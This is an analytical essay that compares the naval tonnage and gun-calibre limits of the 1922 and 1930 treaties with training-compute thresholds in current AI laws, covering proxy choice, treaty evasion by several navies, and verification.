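# Limits on countable measures of power: naval tonnage caps and AI training-compute thresholds

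## What the naval treaties and the AI thresholds count

In November 1921 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy sent delegates to Washington to limit their navies. The treaty they signed the following February set limits on ship tonnage and gun caliber. About a century later, lawmakers in Europe and the United States began to base rules for advanced artificial intelligence on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Governments use tons and operations as proxies for what worries them, fighting power in 1921 and dangerous capability now, because nobody can measure those directly. The Washington limits ran until the end of 1936, so there is a full record of how navies responded. The oldest AI threshold dates from October 2023.

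### The Washington limits of 1922

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, chaired the conference and opened it on 12 November by listing ships to be given up. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions in favour of limiting arms, and Hughes told the delegates that the time for resolutions had passed. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) records his plan. Japan would scrap the battleship Mutsu, already launched, and six more ships it was building or preparing to build, among them Kaga and Akagi. Britain would give up four planned battlecruisers and 19 older ships. The United States would scrap its older battleships and 15 unfinished ships on which it had spent more than $330 million.

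The United States would give up 845,740 tons, Britain 583,375 and Japan 448,928, or 1,878,043 in all. An Associated Press report in The Tampa Times put the number of ships at 66, which excludes the four planned British battlecruisers counted in the tonnage. Britain would keep 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10, according to The Spectator (1921). None of the three would build another for ten years.

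A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside when afloat, which equals the ship's own weight. The treaty used standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Calibre is the inside width of a gun barrel, and a shell twice as wide weighs roughly eight times as much. A capital ship is a battleship or a battlecruiser, which has guns of battleship size but thinner armour to make it faster. In 1921 navies compared themselves mainly by how many capital ships they had. A cruiser is a smaller, faster warship for scouting, guarding trade routes and patrolling colonies.

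Hughes got most of what he asked for. The table gives the limits from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), all in standard displacement and tons of 2,240 pounds.

| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Cruisers and other surface warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, total | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons | no total |
| British Empire, total | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons | no total |
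| Japan, total | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons | no total |
| France, total | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons | no total |
| Italy, total | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons | no total |
| Largest single ship | 35,000 tons | 27,000 tons (up to two of 33,000) | 10,000 tons |
| Largest gun | 16 inches | 8 inches | 8 inches |

The capital-ship totals were ceilings on replacement tonnage, which the navies would reach as old ships wore out. In the meantime, each navy could keep only the ships the treaty listed by name. Britain's 22 retained ships came to 580,450 tons, well over its eventual ceiling, and Japan's ten came to 301,320, a little under its own. With a few exceptions, no party could start a replacement until November 1931. One exception let Britain build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each, in return for scrapping four old ones.

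The column for cruisers is blank because the conference failed to agree on a total. Hughes had proposed totals for cruisers and destroyers together (450,000 tons each for America and Britain, 270,000 for Japan) and separate totals for submarines. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) describes how both proposals failed. The British believed they needed 70 cruisers to police the Empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese would accept, and France led the opposition to a British attempt to ban submarines. The delegates settled for a limit on individual ships, based on the British Hawkins class, and each navy could build as many such ships as it could pay for.

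The Washington Naval Treaty never defined a cruiser. For new construction, it defined a capital ship as any warship other than a carrier that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. Ships within both limits had, in effect, no cap on total tonnage. A 12,000-ton cruiser would have counted as a capital ship, and the signatories had promised to start almost none of those for a decade. Cruisers built to the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns became known as treaty cruisers.

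### Training, and the unit that measures it

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with the user's input. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples to improve the model's outputs. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one such multiplication or addition on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP per second, while training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

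Converting these numbers into chips and days makes them easier to picture. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. One H100 would need a little over 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and a hundred thousand of them would need under 12 days at peak speed. Real training runs get well below peak speed from their chips. At a third of peak, the same job would take about five weeks. Performing 10^25 operations would take a tenth as long in each case.

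Developers continue to train a model after the first long run. Fine-tuning uses a smaller and more specialised set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person grades the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well.

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce an answer. A developer can get better results by using more computation per answer, having the model reason at length or make many attempts and keep the best. This is called inference scaling. Distillation is training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the new model some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the work that produced it.

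Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, and it rises as researchers find better methods. Effective compute adjusts for that rise by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since a base year. If a model is trained with 10^25 operations using methods three times as efficient as the base year's, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25.

### The thresholds in December 2026

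AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California act in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, meant for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the definition does not list computation at inference. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, use the same threshold and almost the same wording.

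All three laws also set a revenue threshold. Any developer past 10^26 has some light duties, chiefly to publish a short report with each new model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates, must write, publish and follow a safety framework, assess the model for catastrophic risk, and publish a summary of the results. Catastrophic risk means a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or escape from human control.

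The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold has capabilities that pose a "systemic risk". A developer may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The American federal government had its own threshold for about fifteen months, under President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

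| Rule | Line, in operations | What crossing it sets off | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluation, including adversarial testing; work to assess and reduce systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million revenue: published safety framework and risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
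| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also a disclosure filing with the state and a share of the regulator's costs | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also a disclosure filing, a fee and a yearly outside audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |
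| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Reports to the Commerce Department on training plans, security of the weights and results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

Two of the five rules are operating. New York and Illinois have passed their laws, but no developer has obligations under them yet. Governor Hochul signed New York's final version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July. Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

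Lawyers disagree about whether these laws amount to one standard or several. Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden see a growing patchwork. Pozza, Scott and White at Wiley likewise treat New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues instead that the three laws are close enough to work as a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine is right about what the laws count. All three use the same number of operations, the same list of what goes into the total and the same revenue threshold, and they differ in deadlines, filings and audits.

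Passing the 10^26 threshold brings a developer under the law but does not establish whether its model is dangerous. To assess the danger, the state laws rely on the large developer's own framework, which must define the capabilities that would count as a catastrophic risk and explain how the developer tests for them.

### Caps and trigger thresholds, totals and single units

The naval figures were caps that a party could not lawfully exceed. Britain would have broken the treaty if it had completed a 40,000-ton battleship in 1928. The AI figures are thresholds above which developers take on duties but may lawfully use more compute. A company that trains a model with 10^27 operations in California breaks no rule if it publishes its framework and its reports, and it has the same duties as it would at just over 10^26. These laws come closest to a prohibition in New York and Illinois, where a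 large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a paperwork requirement, and using more training compute does not make it harder to meet.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends this choice on the grounds that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a reasonable argument for requiring little of developers whose models cross the threshold, but it does not show that the threshold is in the right place or that operations are the right thing to count.

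The Washington treaty bound governments to one another with no court above them, whereas the AI laws bind companies, which a state can fine. Under the treaty, each government had to tell the others which capital ships and carriers it was replacing, when it laid the new keels, and the new ships' displacement. A government that disliked the result could ask for a conference or leave on two years' notice. Under New York's AI law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

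A limit is binding when it stops someone from doing what they would otherwise have done, and the usual response is diversion, which means moving effort into whatever the limit leaves alone. A navy at its tonnage cap had a strong motive to divert effort because it was allowed no more tonnage. A company near the threshold of 10^26 operations can exceed it and pay for the compliance work. For a firm with more than $500 million in revenue, that work costs little compared with the training run itself. Naval diversion is therefore better evidence of what would happen under a cap on training compute than of what developers will do under the present laws.

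A total limit caps a whole class or fleet, while a per-unit limit caps one ship, one chip or one model. Diplomats of the period called these "quantitative" and "qualitative" limits. The Washington treaty set both for capital ships. A ceiling of 525,000 tons allowed 15 battleships of the maximum 35,000 tons, or more if they were smaller. Japan's ceiling allowed nine of the largest size, and the French and Italian ceilings allowed five each. Within its ceiling, a navy could have larger ships or more ships, but not both. Cruisers had only a per-unit limit, so a navy could add to its strength by building more of them.

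The AI laws count one model at a time and set no total. If a developer trains ten separate models from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations each, it uses 9 × 10^26 in all, nine times the American threshold, yet none of the ten is a frontier model under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Each would cross the European threshold. Because they set no total, the AI thresholds resemble the cruiser rule of 1922 more than the battleship rule, although developers are allowed to exceed the per-model figure.

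### Chronology

- 1922: Five powers sign the Washington treaty on 6 February, with totals for capital ships and carriers and per-ship limits for all surface warships.
- 1930: A London treaty, with its text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extends the pause in capital-ship building through 1936; Britain, the United States and Japan also accept totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines.
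- 1936: A second London treaty drops the totals and keeps per-ship limits, including 23,000 tons for a carrier in the copy at the National Library of New Zealand.
- 2023: President Biden's executive order of 30 October sets a federal reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, which lasts until January 2025.
- 2026: California's law comes into force on 1 January, and New York and Illinois complete theirs in March and July.

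## Choosing what to count

Some proxies are much better than others, and a bad one may look fine until people start working around it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, looked at past attempts to restrain weapons and concluded that agreements are more workable when they draw a clear line, when the parties can check on one another and when only a few states have to agree. Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, list the properties that make training compute attractive to regulators. The two lists overlap, and together they suggest five tests for a countable measure:

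- It goes up and down with the power that matters.
- Outsiders can check it.
- People know it before the thing exists, so that a rule can act in time.
- Few actors reach the level that matters, so that the rule can leave everyone else alone.
- Nobody can easily get the same power by putting the effort somewhere else.

### Tons and inches in 1921

The US Navy first tried to set limits by asking what each country needed instead of counting ships. In the summer of 1921 Hughes wanted a "yardstick" for the coming conference. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy, reasoned that the United States had to discourage Britain in the Atlantic and stop Japan in the Pacific. From this the Board arrived at ceilings of a million tons of capital ships each for America and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, as Braisted (1991) recounts in *On the General Board of the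 Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. Hughes and his advisers started from the ships that existed, assumed that all new building stopped, and arrived at ceilings about half as high.

Hughes told the conference that the powers should take existing naval strength into account and use capital-ship tonnage as the measure of a navy, with other warships in proportion. A 1934 essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute reprints these principles. In their report to the President, the American delegates later defended the use of existing strength. They argued that the ships already afloat were a fact, whereas any government could cite its needs and ambitions to support any ratio it liked, and nobody could ever settle the argument.

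The negotiations over cruisers support the delegates' view. At a second naval conference, at Geneva in 1927, Britain was still asking for at least 70 cruisers, and the conference collapsed. Britain had the same empire to patrol two years later, when a new Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, offered to settle for 50, according to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*.

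Tonnage tracked fighting power fairly well, at least for battleships, because a bigger hull has room for more of everything. *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989) describes why the Board resisted a British plan for smaller battleships. American ships needed room for armour and internal compartments to keep them afloat when damaged, and for enough oil to steam more than 10,000 nautical miles, because the country had few Pacific bases. But tonnage was only a rough measure. In 1925 the Board complained that the American battle line, nominally equal to Britain's, had shorter-ranged guns, less speed and two fewer ships.

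Gun calibre was a rougher guide, because it indicated how far a ship could shoot much better than it indicated the ship's firepower. An 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch one, but the 6-inch gun fired nine rounds a minute to the 8-inch gun's three, so it fired about a quarter more weight of shell per minute. The faster rate of fire mattered to Admiral William Pratt, the chief naval adviser to the American delegation in 1930. Rear Admiral J. M. Reeves of the General Board preferred the 8-inch gun anyway, Price reports, because its longer range would let a cruiser break up an attack before it came close.

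Battleships did very well on the practical tests. Robert Farley, in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*, calls them "easy to define and hard to hide". A battleship took years to build in a known yard, its designers fixed the displacement and the guns before work began, and only a handful of navies could afford one. Japan did build some ships over the limits, but only slightly.

The admirals were the best-informed people available, but they did worst at judging what might replace a battleship. Before the London conference of 1930, Henry Stimson, by then Secretary of State, asked the members of the General Board about aircraft. The chairman, Rear Admiral Andrew Long, said he would not feel "at all alarmed" aboard a battleship under air attack, and his colleagues saw aircraft mainly as scouts and spotters for the big guns. Within twelve years aircraft had sunk battleships at Taranto, at Pearl Harbor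 and off Malaya.

### The yardstick of 1929

By the late 1920s, the trouble with plain tonnage was how it counted cruisers. The Americans wanted heavy treaty cruisers, while the British wanted large numbers of smaller ships with 6-inch guns and already had many of them. A ton-for-ton ceiling would count a ton of new heavy cruiser the same as a ton of worn-out light cruiser. In February 1929 Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's leading authority on naval limitation, suggested a formula to the State Department for valuing the smaller cruisers against the larger.

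On 22 April the American diplomat Hugh Gibson proposed such a "yardstick" to a League of Nations commission at Geneva. He privately told Robert Craigie of the British Foreign Office that the formula was ready "in the President's safe". Hall found no justification for that statement. When the British asked about the formula in June, Gibson explained that President Hoover had sent it back to the Navy Department to be fixed.

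Hoover's officials then had to invent a way to measure naval strength. On 11 July Stimson telegraphed the factors to Charles Dawes, his ambassador in London. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929) lists displacement, guns and age. It leaves out armour and speed on the ground that they depend on the other factors. Stimson did not expect "a mathematical nicety". A later State Department telegram used the treaty cruiser as the standard unit and suggested 20 years as a cruiser's useful life.

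Stimson had also sketched a scale that counted a ton of light cruiser as 90 per cent of a ton of destroyer, and a ton of heavy cruiser as 90 per cent of a ton of light cruiser. On this scale, 10,000 tons of heavy cruiser would equal 9,000 tons of light cruiser or 8,100 tons of destroyer. (Hall's worked example reverses these ratios.) The General Board rejected the scale because destroyers and cruisers do different jobs, so no conversion rate could make them equivalent.

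Two formulas for comparing cruisers with cruisers did emerge that summer. Jones proposed

E = D × A × G

where E is battle efficiency, D displacement, A a factor for age and G a factor for gun calibre. A new ship has an A of 1.00 and loses 0.02 a year, which leaves 0.60 after 20 years. For G, Jones set the 8-inch gun at 1.00 and the 6-inch gun at 0.96, so close because the smaller gun's speed of fire made up for its lighter shell. The Board left guns out and proposed

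E = D × A, with A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

where n is the ship's age in years and K a constant. Braisted reports that the Board put a cruiser's value at 20 years at half the original, which implies a K of about 972. Under this rule a ship keeps nearly all its value for the first few years and then declines faster and faster.

The American light cruiser *Omaha* is a good test case. She entered service in February 1923, according to Haze Gray's *US Cruisers List*, so she was six years old in the summer of 1929. A displacement of 7,050 tons fits the Board's fleet totals. The table compares her with a new treaty cruiser.

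| | New treaty cruiser | *Omaha*, 1929 | *Omahas* equal to one treaty cruiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tonnage | 10,000 | 7,050 | 1.42 |
| Board's formula | 10,000 | 6,673 | 1.50 |
| Jones's formula | 10,000 | 5,956 | 1.68 |

The two formulas, both from American admirals, differ by 12 per cent on a single ship. Across the US Navy's ten ships of the class, the gap comes to about 7,200 tons, the equivalent of one new light cruiser. How to count a ship's age was also open to dispute. The Admiralty told Parliament in 1924 that for light cruisers one year of war service should count as two of peace (Hansard, 1924). Under Jones's formula, three years of war would then lower a ship's value by another 6 per cent of its original value. The General Board had correctly warned in June that extra factors would bring "complexity and disagreement on evaluation".

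The yardstick's only real trial came at the White House on 11 September. MacDonald had proposed 50 British cruisers totalling 339,000 tons. To match them, the Board asked for 21 treaty cruisers, the ten *Omahas* and eight new 6-inch cruisers, also totalling 339,000 tons. Hoover was angry that nobody had used the yardstick, and he made the Board's secretary apply it on the spot. Adjusting for age and displacement reduced the eight new ships to five, and also adjusting for gun calibre reduced them to four and a half. Hoover took four as the Board's idea of parity. The Board replied that it had only vouched for the arithmetic, and that evening the two sides compromised on five new ships and a total of about 315,000 tons.

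The formula changed the American total by roughly 24,000 tons, or 7 per cent, but did not settle the main dispute. The Americans wanted 21 cruisers with 8-inch guns, and MacDonald would accept 18. He was worried about Japan, which was asking for seven-tenths of the American number. Seven-tenths of the 23 cruisers the Americans had first wanted would have given Japan 16, one more than Britain's 15, while seven-tenths of 18 would have given it 13. Even a perfect formula for comparing American and British ships could not have resolved this concern.

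By late June, Gibson had told Craigie that if each side stated its minimum requirements, the yardstick "could be made to fit in with the result". Hall concludes that it became a way of justifying a settlement rather than a basis for one. At the London conference, Stimson simply proposed numbers. Time's *Conference Brutal Parallels* reported that the United States would have 18 heavy cruisers to Britain's 15, a lead of 30,000 tons, while Britain would lead by 42,000 tons in 6-inch ships. That trade makes 1.4 tons of light cruiser worth one ton of heavy cruiser. Jones's gun factor would have given 1.04 tons for ships of the same age.

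The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) called this kind of parity "a fiction" but said this did not matter so long as the powers kept the peace. That seems fair. The yardstick described a warship better than tonnage alone did, but it needed agreed weights, and each side judged proposed weights by the fleet they produced.

### Training compute on the same tests

Nobody in 1921 had a law relating tons to battles won. AI researchers have something closer to one, which they call scaling laws. They measure a model's loss, meaning the error in its predictions on data it did not see in training. As developers increase compute, and increase the data and the number of weights along with it, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

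L ∝ C^(−b)

where L is loss, C is training compute and b is a small positive number. When Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted such a curve to language models in 2020, b came out at about 0.05, so that ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. An 11 per cent cut may sound small, but models with lower loss have generally been able to do more, and developers have spent enormous sums on the strength of that pattern.

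The link between a model's loss and what it can do is much rougher. Pistillo and colleagues cite the models OpenAI trained while developing GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The smaller models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. That may be true and still not help a regulator, who cares whether the answer works. Scaling laws give good reason to expect a much larger model to be more capable, but they do not establish the number of operations at which a particular danger begins.

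Compute thresholds also miss some dangers. A team repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to look for toxic molecules, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less compute to train than a frontier language model. Biden's order accounted for this by setting a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but in some fields even a low threshold would not help.

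Compute does better on the practical tests, and the case for it has always relied on them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made that case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), before any of the state laws existed. They argued that large-scale compute is detectable because it requires big data centres full of specialised chips, that suppliers can withhold it because chips are physical goods, that regulators can count it, and that a few companies control the supply chain. Data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, are easy to copy and hard to trace.

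Pistillo and colleagues add that a developer can estimate a large run's compute in advance, because it has to reserve the chips and time. A naval architect could likewise state a ship's displacement before the yard laid the keel. A compute threshold also exempts small firms and universities, since large runs cost millions of dollars, but any fixed threshold protects them less over time. Pistillo and colleagues count two models above 10^23 operations in 2017 and more than 200 by the time they wrote.

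The main weakness of training compute as a measure appears to be that developers can replace some of it with better algorithms, further work on a model after its main training run, or heavier computation when the model is used. Pistillo and colleagues accept this, and want a threshold to act as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it.

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who then led Cohere's research lab, argues that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Governments that set a threshold assume they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and in Hooker's view the field has a poor record of doing so. Smaller models also keep outperforming older, larger ones. If governments insist on thresholds, she recommends adjusting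 them over time and using them alongside other indicators of risk.

Hooker is right that no fixed number of operations marks the start of danger, and the evidence from Pistillo and colleagues supports her. How much this matters depends on whether the number is a trigger or a cap. If a harmless model exceeds a trigger threshold, its developer loses some time and money on reports and tests, whereas a cap would prevent the model from being built. Her objection applies fully to both kinds of rule when a dangerous model is below the limit, because regulators will be falsely reassured unless they have some other way of finding it.

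### Other things a regulator could count

A limit could count the money spent on training. Every company keeps accounts, and legislators understand dollar amounts. But a dollar buys more computation every year, so a fixed dollar limit would allow larger and larger training runs. The total also depends on which expenses are included. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for under $6 million. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that R1 almost certainly learned from the outputs of Western models. If so, that figure leaves out what other companies paid to build those models.

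The three state laws already use company size, measured by a $500 million revenue threshold, to decide who carries the heavier duties. Revenue is easy to audit, and the threshold spares firms that could not afford the compliance work. But revenue has almost nothing to do with danger, since a laboratory funded by investors could train one of the strongest models in the world with next to no revenue.

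A limit on the number of chips a developer owns would be the closest equivalent to a total tonnage limit. Chips are physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and a government could know how many a developer held before it trained anything. But developers can also use chips they don't own. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services, which rent out computing by the hour. The number of chips owned is also a poor guide to the computation used to train any one model, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers.

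Tested capability comes closest to what regulators care about. If they worry that a model could help someone make a weapon, they can test for that. But a full test has to wait until the developer has built the model. Pistillo and colleagues warn that some abilities appear only after fine-tuning or better prompting, so a low score may reflect the tester's skill as much as the model's limits. Capability scores also share the yardstick's problem, since somebody has to choose the tests and decide how much each one counts, and the companies and governments with a stake in the answer will argue over both.

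Measuring compute and testing capabilities work better together than either does alone. A regulator can learn a model's compute early and cheaply, and use it to decide which models need expensive testing. Compute only has to be a rough guide for that purpose. It would have to be a much better one to serve as the basis of a cap, because no later test would correct its errors.

### The objection that AI is not a weapon to be counted

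Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, reject the whole approach. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that suits the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control. AI, they argue, is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete for it through chips, factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. They add that China would sign a treaty and cheat. (A note at the end discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing the count-and-cap argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of the authors.)

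Part of this argument is hard to dispute. Scharre and Lamberth, who are much more hopeful about arms control, also think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, because the technology is so widely available and has so many civilian uses. A rule that tried to sort good uses from bad by inspecting models would run into the problem that the same model can write a brief or a phishing campaign.

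Counting training compute avoids that problem because the count happens at an earlier stage. Whatever people later do with the model, a training run of 10^26 operations is a large and unusual industrial undertaking that very few organisations can attempt. The naval powers also agreed limits despite dual use. Britain had about five times as many large merchant ships fit for conversion into cruisers as the United States did, and Jones complained about this for years. The treaties still limited battleships, because nobody could turn a liner into one. Counting works best for the most advanced and specialised forms of a technology, which for now include the largest training runs.

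Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy also depends on counting. They want strict export controls on chips, cloud access and software to keep computing power from China and other rivals. To enforce such controls, officials must decide which chips are powerful enough to restrict and find out where they go. If they can do that, then compute is a quantity a government can define and track. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly answer that a seller doesn't need the buyer's consent to refuse a sale, while a treaty ceiling needs an adversary to admit inspectors. That is a strong argument against trusting a compute treaty with China, but it applies much less to a state law that makes a company in California report its own training runs.

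Even sellers still have difficulty checking where their hardware ends up. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

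## Defining the quantity and checking the count

A warship gets lighter at sea as it burns oil and its crew eats the stores, so the Washington powers had to agree on how heavily loaded a ship should be when measured before they could limit tonnage. Naval architects then designed ships to fit that definition. Lawyers who write compute thresholds similarly have to define where a training run begins and ends, since neither point is obvious. Both kinds of limit also require a way to check whether reported figures are true.

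### What standard displacement left out

The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States defines standard displacement as that of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", with ammunition, food, drinking water and stores aboard. It excludes only fuel and reserve boiler water.

The delegates could have included some share of the fuel, such as half or two-thirds. Naval Gazing explains that the Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific. Suppose the limit had been 10,000 tons with full tanks, and an American cruiser needed 3,000 tons of oil where an Italian one, built for the Mediterranean, needed 1,500. The American designer would have had 7,000 tons left for hull, engines, guns and armour, and the Italian 8,500. With fuel left out, both had 10,000. The American ship still needed a bigger hull to hold her oil, but this used up much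 less of the limit than counting the extra oil would have.

Under this compromise, no ship ever sailed in the condition the treaty described, and navies worked out standard displacement on paper. The opening totals were also less uniform than they looked, because ships already finished in 1922 kept the weights their own navies had given them. The London treaty of 1930, which NavWeaps reproduces, set a separate rule for submarines that excluded lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water as well as fuel.

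Designers had an incentive to move weight into categories the definition excluded. In the comments at Naval Gazing, a reader recalls American cruisers on which the navy relabelled half the ammunition storage as "emergency reserves". The site's author adds that battleships had layers of compartments along their sides to protect against torpedoes, some of them designed to hold liquid that would absorb an explosion. A navy that kept these dry in peacetime could leave the liquid out of the ship's weight.

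The United States gained carrier tonnage by reading the treaty generously when it built *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The navy converted them from unfinished capital ships, as the treaty allowed, but could not make effective carriers within the 33,000-ton limit. Another clause let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines when they rebuilt existing ships, and the United States decided that this covered the two conversions. Each ship weighed 36,000 tons but counted as 33,000. Together they used 66,000 tons of the American carrier allowance of 135,000, which left 69,000 for other carriers instead of 63,000.

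### Ships heavier than their declared weight

The Americans did this openly. Japan, Italy and Germany declared figures they knew to be false. The table compares declared and actual standard displacement in tons.

| Class | Declared | Actual | Excess | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* (United States) | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% | Open, on a generous reading of the treaty |
| *Zara* (Italy) | 10,000 | about 11,300 to 11,700 | 13–17% | Deliberate, from the design stage |
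| *Mogami* (Japan) | 8,500 | about 11,200 | 32% | Deliberate, made worse by a design overrun |
| *Scharnhorst* (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% | Deliberate concealment; the navy blamed an overrun |
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% | The same |

The *Zaras* were treaty cruisers with unusually thick armour. Italian designers could not fit that armour, eight 8-inch guns and a high speed into 10,000 tons, and the navy accepted the extra weight.

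Japan set the public tonnage of the *Mogamis* by dividing up its treaty allowance. According to Navypedia, the London treaty of 1930 left Japan able to build 50,955 tons of cruisers by the end of 1936, and the naval staff planned four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, for a total of 50,900. The staff then asked for fifteen 6.1-inch guns and heavy torpedoes on each of the first four ships. The designers worked to about 9,500 tons, so the navy knew from the start that the public figure was at least 1,000 tons too low. Each ship ended up about 1,700 tons heavier still because of weight the designers had not foreseen. Together, the four ships exceeded the tonnage Japan counted under the treaty by about 10,800 tons.

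Germany was bound by its own agreements with Britain. An agreement of June 1935 let it build up to 35 per cent of British tonnage, and another of July 1937 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and required each side to notify the other of its plans. *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938), a February memorandum catalogued by the Nuremberg Trials Project, lists true and notified weights side by side. In it, an officer explains that the navy should not notify higher weights than Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish, because Germany might otherwise take the blame for an arms race.

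Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, admitted the breach at his trial in 1946. He said in *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* that the ships had grown because German yards had not built heavy warships for many years and the navy kept adding internal bulkheads to make the ships harder to sink. The navy had reported the original design weight and never corrected it.

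Some of that may be true, but it does not explain the memorandum. The same list includes a planned battleship called "H". The navy expected her to weigh 56,200 tons and had three lower figures ready, 46,850, 45,000 and 43,000, each with a matching false draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). Construction problems cannot explain a false weight for a ship that no yard had started. According to the tribunal's judgment, which PHDN reproduces, the falsification for capital ships was 20 per cent.

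Germany gained less from the lie than one might expect, because it could have declared every ship honestly and stayed within its total. That total was 35 per cent of Britain's 525,000 tons of capital ships, or 183,750 tons. Germany's four new battleships really weighed 146,000 tons together, and Raeder's lawyer put its three older armoured ships at about 34,000, which makes about 180,000. The *Scharnhorsts* were also under the per-ship limit at their true weight. Only the two *Bismarcks* exceeded it, and they would have been lawful once Britain and Germany raised it to 45,000 tons in June 1938.

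### What the other navies could find out

The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Each government had to send the others the weight, length, beam and mean draught of every new capital ship and carrier, and the others had to trust those figures or check them through their own spies and attachés. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the Cold War treaties on strategic missiles, SALT I and SALT II, also relied on each side's own intelligence.

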